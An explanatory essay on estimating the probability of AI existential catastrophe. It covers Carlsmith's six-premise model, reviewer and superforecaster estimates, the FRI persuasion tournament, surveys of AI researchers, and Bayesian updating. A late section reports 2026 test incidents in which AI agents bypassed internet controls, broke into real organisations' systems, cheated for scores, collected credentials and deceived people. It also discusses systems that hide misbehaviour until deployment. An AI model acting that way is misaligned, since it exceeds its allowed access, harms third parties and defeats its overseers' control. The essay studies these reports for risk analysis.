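According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, uncertainty made a real difference to the Fermi paradox because of the question being asked. Whether the galaxy is empty depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and wider ranges put more of it there. The probability of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is the mean of the distribution. If a thousand planets like ours had risks drawn at random from the 32 products, we should expect about 51 to be lost, although most would have had a risk below 5.1%.

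Anyone can easily explore a disagreement by changing one premise in the model and seeing how the total changes. But the model treats the premises' uncertainties as independent, so it doesn't show the effect of a mistake that affects several of them. It also has no total for a few reviewers, who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. Users can't express that kind of doubt with the sliders, though they can give some weight to broader arguments from outside the six premises.

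## Comparing the people who give estimates

One way to check an estimate of existential risk is to ask other people the same questions. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put his premises to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Their median estimate was 1%.

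### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagree

The numbered columns are Carlsmith's premises: (1) the systems become possible by 2070, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) safe versions are much harder to build, (4) power-seeking systems do a trillion dollars of damage, (5) humanity permanently loses power, and (6) this is an existential catastrophe. Reviewers could state their overall figure separately, so it may not equal the product of their six probabilities. Soares wrote down his six credences to test whether adding steps lowered his answer.

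| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
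| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous A | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| **Superforecasters (median)** | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous B | Over 99% | 50% | None | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
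| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The median of the twelve reviewers' overall figures is just under 3%. The MTAIR model gives about 9%, perhaps because it has no total for a few of the reviewers.

Wallace and Anonymous A both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build the systems by 2070, but thinks that if the first three premises hold, a trillion dollars of damage is almost certain. Anonymous A expects that someone will be able to build them by then, but doubts that they would do that much damage. If somebody built such a system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and Anonymous A's to only 2.5%.

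Logarithms help to show which premises cause most of the spread. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so we can divide the variation in the totals among the premises:

share of premise i = cov(log pᵢ, log P) / var(log P)

Here pᵢ is a reviewer's credence in premise i, P is the product of that reviewer's six credences, and the covariance and variance are calculated across reviewers. The six shares add up to 100%.

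For the ten reviewers who gave all six credences, premise 3 accounts for 46% of the variation and premise 5 for 36%. These shares are largely due to Thorstad's answers. His paper on power-seeking gave no credence for premise 3, but as a reviewer he gave 0.1%. Without him, premises 3 and 5 still account for the most variation, at about 24% each, but premises 1 and 4 follow closely at 19% and 18%. Incentives account for 4%. Settling any single disagreement would therefore not bring the reviewers together.

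The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they are more worried than he is that people will build dangerous systems. They are much less worried about what happens next, and their median for premise 5 is one-eighth of his estimate. Multiplying all six medians gives 0.2%, although the panel's median overall estimate was 1%. The two figures need not match because the medians can come from different people, and the biases that Yudkowsky described may also have lowered the product.

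Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. That is fair, but replacing the forecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only to 0.5%.

### How far should Carlsmith have moved?

He lowered his estimate a little. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that if a high figure from the panel would have made him more worried, a low one had to make him less worried. This is because his starting credence had to equal the average of the credences he would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely he thought each result was.

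Suppose he started at 5%, thought there was a 70% chance that the panel's figure would be lower than his, and would have raised his estimate to 8% otherwise. Then if the figure is lower, he has to drop to (5 − 0.3 × 8)/0.7, or 3.7%. If he had been 90% sure of a lower figure, he would have to drop only to 4.7%. He thinks he would have expected a lower figure, but he didn't write down a forecast beforehand, so nobody can say exactly how far he should have moved.

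### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The members of Good Judgment's panel mostly talked to one another. In a larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get superforecasters and subject experts to persuade each other in a tournament held from June to October 2022. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. FRI's tournament was designed with that problem in mind.

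The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. A permanent dystopia with billions of survivors would count as neither, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Ord's estimates.

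Hadshar's summary, written with FRI, gives the medians for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the quartiles for extinction.

| Risk from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| Extinction: median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |
| Catastrophe: median | 12% | 2.13% |

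The AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates for extinction differ by a factor of eight, but estimates also vary widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, compared with 88 superforecasters.

The gap may exist because superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking people to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the economy to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. So the superforecasters mostly doubted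 that AGI would kill everyone, which fits the low credences that Good Judgment's panel gave to Carlsmith's later premises.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This looks more like a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is, since knowledge of AI can hardly explain high estimates for the other two risks.

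### Paying people to predict one another

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Each participant gave her own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers rewarded the accuracy of these predictions about the others.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this might happen because if you expect everyone else to aim for the truth, your best guess about their answers is your best guess about the truth.

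People can also agree on something false. Suppose each member of a group earns more the closer her estimate is to the group's median. Each then does best by giving whatever median everyone expects, whether that is 3% or 0.3%. On a question with plenty of evidence, people can use the evidence to predict the median. There is much less evidence about AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's own published medians now give forecasters a convenient number to match. Forecasters in a future tournament could therefore agree much more closely without having learned anything about AI.

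The participants who were best at predicting others' estimates, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that group. Hadshar says this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if reciprocal scores correlate with long-range accuracy, but nobody yet knows whether they do. The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

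Participants who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried the other participants were. This lowers their reciprocal scores, but they could still be right about AI.

Answers to questions like these are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a later expert panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from titotal and others. Someone certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

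### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

Participants had four months to talk and could earn money by being persuasive, yet neither side changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions so distant that they would never be embarrassed by the answer. It notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable.

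Some participants give more ordinary reasons. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass human abilities, but the organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15 questions. He also found it hard to get colleagues who thought AI was overhyped to look closely at his reasons for disagreeing. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalls usually waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous.

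According to one commenter, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

The tournament does not establish that argument cannot settle the question. An eightfold disagreement between two well-informed groups would suggest this if they had examined each other's best arguments in detail, but many participants seem never to have done so. Time and better AI did not obviously reduce the disagreement, though. When FRI went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their earlier views.

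Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups' estimates. He lowered it to between 20 and 25%, and said he was following the participants' example by refusing to go further.

### The first questions to resolve

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

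Neither group's forecasters, as individuals, did better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

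Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
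| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because they all depend on the same rapid improvement in language models. If that one cause explains all of them, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by roughly the ratio for a single outcome, between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

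The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups expected too much of it. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' was 600,000.

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, but the first mistake doesn't imply the second. Most of their disagreement with the experts was about what capable AI would do, not how quickly AI would improve. A superforecaster who fully corrected her forecast of AI progress could still put the risk at 1%, as her colleagues did when they assumed AGI by 2070.

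### What a correlation near zero can mean

FRI also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the short-range results are no reason to trust the worried participants over the calm ones, or the reverse.

There are several possible explanations. Skill at short-range forecasting might have nothing to do with judging the distant future. It might matter, but be equally common among people with very different assumptions about AI. Or skilled forecasters might really tend towards higher or lower estimates, and the data might be too noisy to reveal it. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and it weakens the correlation we observe:

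observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is −0.3, so better forecasters tend to give lower estimates, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in forecasting scores. The observed correlation would then be about −0.15. With 169 people, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a correlation of −0.15 would barely be distinguishable from chance. All the participants were also fairly good forecasters, which makes differences in skill harder to detect.

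More data would help somewhat. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser found no good evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The tournament will provide some evidence in 2030, when its next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

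FRI has since asked about harms far less severe than extinction. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Researchers will eventually be able to check such forecasts, but accuracy on them would be only indirect evidence of accuracy about extinction.

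### Who ends up giving estimates

Estimators may share a bias because of how they were selected. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this makes most estimates for AI too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who agree. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Some forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it worry about extinction. The logarithmic score might add to the bias because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so an unsure forecaster might choose a figure near the top of her range.

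In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. We can't tell from this whether the meetups made people worried, or whether people who had studied the arguments and found them convincing then sought out others who shared their view.

Carlsmith was also surrounded by people who took the danger seriously. His employer, for whom he wrote the report, also paid for the superforecasters' reviews. He doesn't say how much his 5% already allows for his being more worried than many other thoughtful people, so a reader can't tell how much further to correct it for the influence of his circle.

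There are also reasons to expect estimates to be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these but find them less persuasive, and leave them out because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their figures. That may be a sensible rule for making laws, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether 5% is too high or too low.

AI researchers might prefer not to think that their own work is dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same point to argue that estimates are too high, because more powerful technology can do more harm, but someone optimistic about what AI can do might equally expect it to turn out well. Forecasters do well on most short-range questions by assuming that nothing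 dramatic will happen, as the success of the no-change rule showed. After hundreds of such questions, they may make the same assumption on the rare one where it fails, and they could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. In the discussion under FRI's announcement, an FRI employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because they were more used to probabilities or already had firm views. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would be too large to ignore, and that somebody should test for it.

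The estimate can also change depending on which good forecasters are chosen. Another commenter noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record in other competitions, gives higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that he had picked only a few examples and that his own estimate was also high.

### The newest survey of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but respondents spend much less time on each answer. The best-known series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after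 excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the previous round, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

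Most people answer this kind of question with a round number, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Its doubling in a year therefore doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few more in every hundred had chosen 5%. The mean rose by much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

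Only about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the non-respondents would have given lower probabilities, to about 95%, if none would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't work out from the answers alone how far the true share is from 51%. In an *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. But it accepts that the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on.

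The wording of the questions also had a large effect on the answers. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they said 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey.

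Estimates can differ greatly when both the wording of the question and the people answering it change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the extinction question that the organisers of a Harvard event adapted for their audience. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60%, about ten times the 5% that researchers gave in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and the organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development to the question.

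### Why agreement may not add much

Even a perfectly representative survey would not remove errors that everyone shares. Suppose n people's estimates are equally noisy, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.5, twelve reviewers provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 1,580 survey respondents provide as much as 2.0. If ρ is 0.2, the equivalent numbers are 3.8 and 5.0. The equivalent number of independent people cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI risk, since measuring it would require knowing the true probability.

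*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models had presumably learned from much of the same text, including many human discussions of AI risk. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of what people have written than of whether 10% is correct.

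People also read one another's estimates, so similar estimates may not be independent. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The same week, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it. Before counting these as two separate opinions, a reader would need to know what Hinton would have said if nobody had mentioned 10%.

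## Finding indirect evidence for single components

Asking more people adds little if they all learned from the same few arguments, so an estimate like Carlsmith's also needs evidence about the world. No observation before 2070 is likely to confirm or refute his 5%, but some observations bear on a single premise, and a reader can work out how much they should change the overall estimate.

### When a premise comes true

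Suppose that by 2035 everyone agrees that premises 1 and 2 are true. Setting both probabilities to 1 nearly doubles Carlsmith's original estimate, to 9.9%, and people will be tempted to say that events have confirmed his argument.

They have confirmed only the first two premises. His 40% for premise 3 already assumed that people could build the systems and had strong reasons to, so learning that both are true gives him no reason to change it. The total rises because futures to which he gave a 48% probability have been ruled out. If you give a football team a 50% chance of reaching the final and a 50% chance of winning it once there, your estimate of its chance of winning the cup rises from 25% to 50% when it reaches the final, but this doesn't test your figure for the final itself. Likewise, a critic who always accepted premises 1 and 2 but rejected premise 3 would have no reason to change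 their mind in 2035.

Usually, though, we learn more than just that a premise is true. Premise 1 covers any date up to 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time to work out how to make the systems safe. Suppose Carlsmith would have given premise 3 a 55% chance if the systems arrived before 2040 and 30% if they arrived later, and thought that 40% of the cases in which they arrive would be early ones. His overall figure for premise 3 would still be 40%. An arrival in 2035 would then raise it to 55% and the total to 13.6%. Of the rise from 5.1%, about 4.7 points come from setting the probability of the confirmed premises to 100%. Only the other 3.7 reflect evidence about premise 3, and they depend on two more subjective estimates.

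### The incidents of 2026

More direct evidence about premise 3 has also begun to appear. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and lists several kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed: the agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

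Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

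The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

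To update on such incidents, a reader needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the incidents if premise 3 is true divided by the probability of seeing them if it is false. If these probabilities are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives even odds, so the probability of premise 3 rises to 50% and the total to 6.4%.

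### Where the 1.5 comes from

That ratio is as much a judgement as the 40% it modifies, and people who know the incidents well could reasonably choose quite different values.

Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If a safe model would also have attacked a real company after its developers told it that everything was simulated, the ratio for those incidents is close to 1. But one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, which doesn't fit this reading, though another stopped. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group to use. This looks much more like the behaviour premise 3 describes, and a reader who focuses on it might choose a ratio of 3, which would raise the probability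 of premise 3 to 67% and the total to 8.6%.

One way to challenge a proposed ratio is to ask what its author would have concluded from a summer without incidents. If the probability of incidents was 60% if premise 3 is true and 40% if it is false, their absence should have lowered the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 31%. Probabilities of 3% and 2% also have a ratio of 1.5, but then the absence of incidents would have lowered it very little. Someone who treats the incidents as important evidence for premise 3, but whose view would barely have changed without them, must have thought them very unlikely whether or not premise 3 is true. Few people wrote down what they expected, so it is easy to invent the probabilities afterwards.

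The three reports also aren't independent evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each, which would bring premise 3 to 69% and the total to 8.9%, assumes that they are. AISI's report covers Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also appear in those companies' own reports. All three organisations were testing similar skills with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic began its review because of what OpenAI had disclosed. If a single weakness in how companies train or test their models explains all the incidents, the second and third reports add much less evidence than the first.

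They also do not establish how often models behave like this. Anthropic saw the behaviour in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and AISI saw it in ten, or about 1 in 12. The difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

### Evidence that moves two premises

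Even a correct ratio for premise 3 would not be enough to work out the new total, because the same evidence can also change the probability of a later premise. Premise 3 could be true because unsafe systems misbehave openly and are hard to fix, or because they behave well until somebody deploys them. Open misbehaviour in a test is evidence for the first possibility but may be evidence against the second, since a system trying to look safe would have avoided it.

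Suppose a reader starts by thinking that each is 20% likely:

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of such incidents | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 is true and unsafe systems misbehave openly | 20% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Premise 3 is true and unsafe systems hide it | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Premise 3 is false | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The ratio for premise 3 as a whole is still 1.5, and its probability still rises to 50%. But systems that misbehave openly now account for three quarters of that 50%, and people have a better chance of catching them. If the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 45% with open misbehaviour and 85% with hidden misbehaviour, the probability of premise 4 falls from 65%, Carlsmith's estimate, to 55%. The total is then 5.4%, hardly more than before. Updating only premise 3 would give 6.4%.

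The incidents caused far less damage than premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars. If the whole clean-up had cost $100 million, that would be a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A small loss in a test isn't a failed attempt to cause a trillion-dollar loss, so it can't show that the premise is false, but it isn't the first part of such a loss either.

How people responded may be more informative. Carlsmith left a 35% chance that premise 4 was false, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. These incidents did serve as warnings. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, and OpenAI delayed training runs and tightened its controls. But a team at OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and the people handling a related security problem in July still did not know how serious it was. The two organisations that Anthropic had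 managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. AISI adds that in several of its cases only an alert person stopped the agent from succeeding. A reader could use this evidence to either raise or lower their probability for premise 4.

### Asking for the ratios in advance

A better procedure is to have people state, before an event happens, how they would react to it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to its tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

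The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned expert spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls at which each summarised the other's position.

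The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. As in the tournament, futures in which billions of people survive under the control of machines did not count. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since the two groups gave similar lists when the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side.

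The participants' main task was to find events that could be checked by 2030 and would change their minds. For each event, they estimated its probability and the risk they would assign if it happened. The organisers calculated the risk each person should assign if the event did not happen. The table gives some of the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
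|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
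| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

These are medians from different people, so a row need not fit together as one person's beliefs would.

The event in the first row was among the best the participants found for bringing the two sides together. For a typical pair, its outcome would narrow the gap by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is a small change in percentage points, but the sceptics' estimates could change greatly in relative terms. If evaluators did find these abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, and the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times theirs instead of 250 times.

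The sceptics' expected change in credence was bound to be small, because a person's possible future credences must average out to her current one. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, so she must think any event that would raise her credence that far is unlikely.

Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would follow the superforecasters, and the concerned group would follow the safety researchers. This is reasonable if those people would change their minds only in response to something important. But the question doesn't identify what that would be, so it is a poor guide to what evidence to look for.

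Rosenberg and colleagues also found six questions whose answers would not change the risk estimate of the typical member of either group. One was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the kinds of subgoal that instrumental convergence predicts. The concerned group thought this 65% likely and the sceptics 14%, and one participant remarked that such a demonstration would not be very difficult. Both groups therefore treated this evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 1, although it sounds directly relevant to premise 3.

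However, their stated reactions were not very stable. The organisers asked the question about copying, resources and shutdown twice, with slightly different wording. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 0.25% when participants had about ten minutes, and 1% when they had about an hour. The wording may explain some of the difference, but a fourfold change is large for two nearly identical questions.

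The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030, although a few could resolve early if the event happens. We therefore cannot yet tell which group's short-range forecasts were better, whereas 38 of the tournament's questions already had answers by 2025. The closest candidate for early resolution is the question in the second row of the table. It requires that a system costing at least $10 million seek power and that a developer then try to disable or destroy it. OpenAI says it quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, but a judge would have to decide whether quarantine counts as disabling and whether the agents had been seeking power.

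If the judge said yes to both, the result would favour the concerned group's forecast over the sceptics' by 6 to 1, since the concerned group gave it a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. But the sceptics said they would then put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.2%. They already agreed with the concerned group that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

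### When engineers got their data

Engineers have also multiplied component probabilities to estimate the chance of accidents that had not yet happened. Some of these estimates can now be checked against decades of operation.

The classic example is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team started with events such as a broken pipe, listed the safety systems that would have to fail before the reactor's core melted, and multiplied the probabilities. They had failure records for many of the components, such as pumps and valves. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

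In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group criticised the study's statistics and its handling of failures that share a cause, but could not say whether the final figure was too high or too low. It still recommended wider use of the method. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for about 400 or 500 reactor-years. The study's figure implied about a 2% chance of such an accident in that time.

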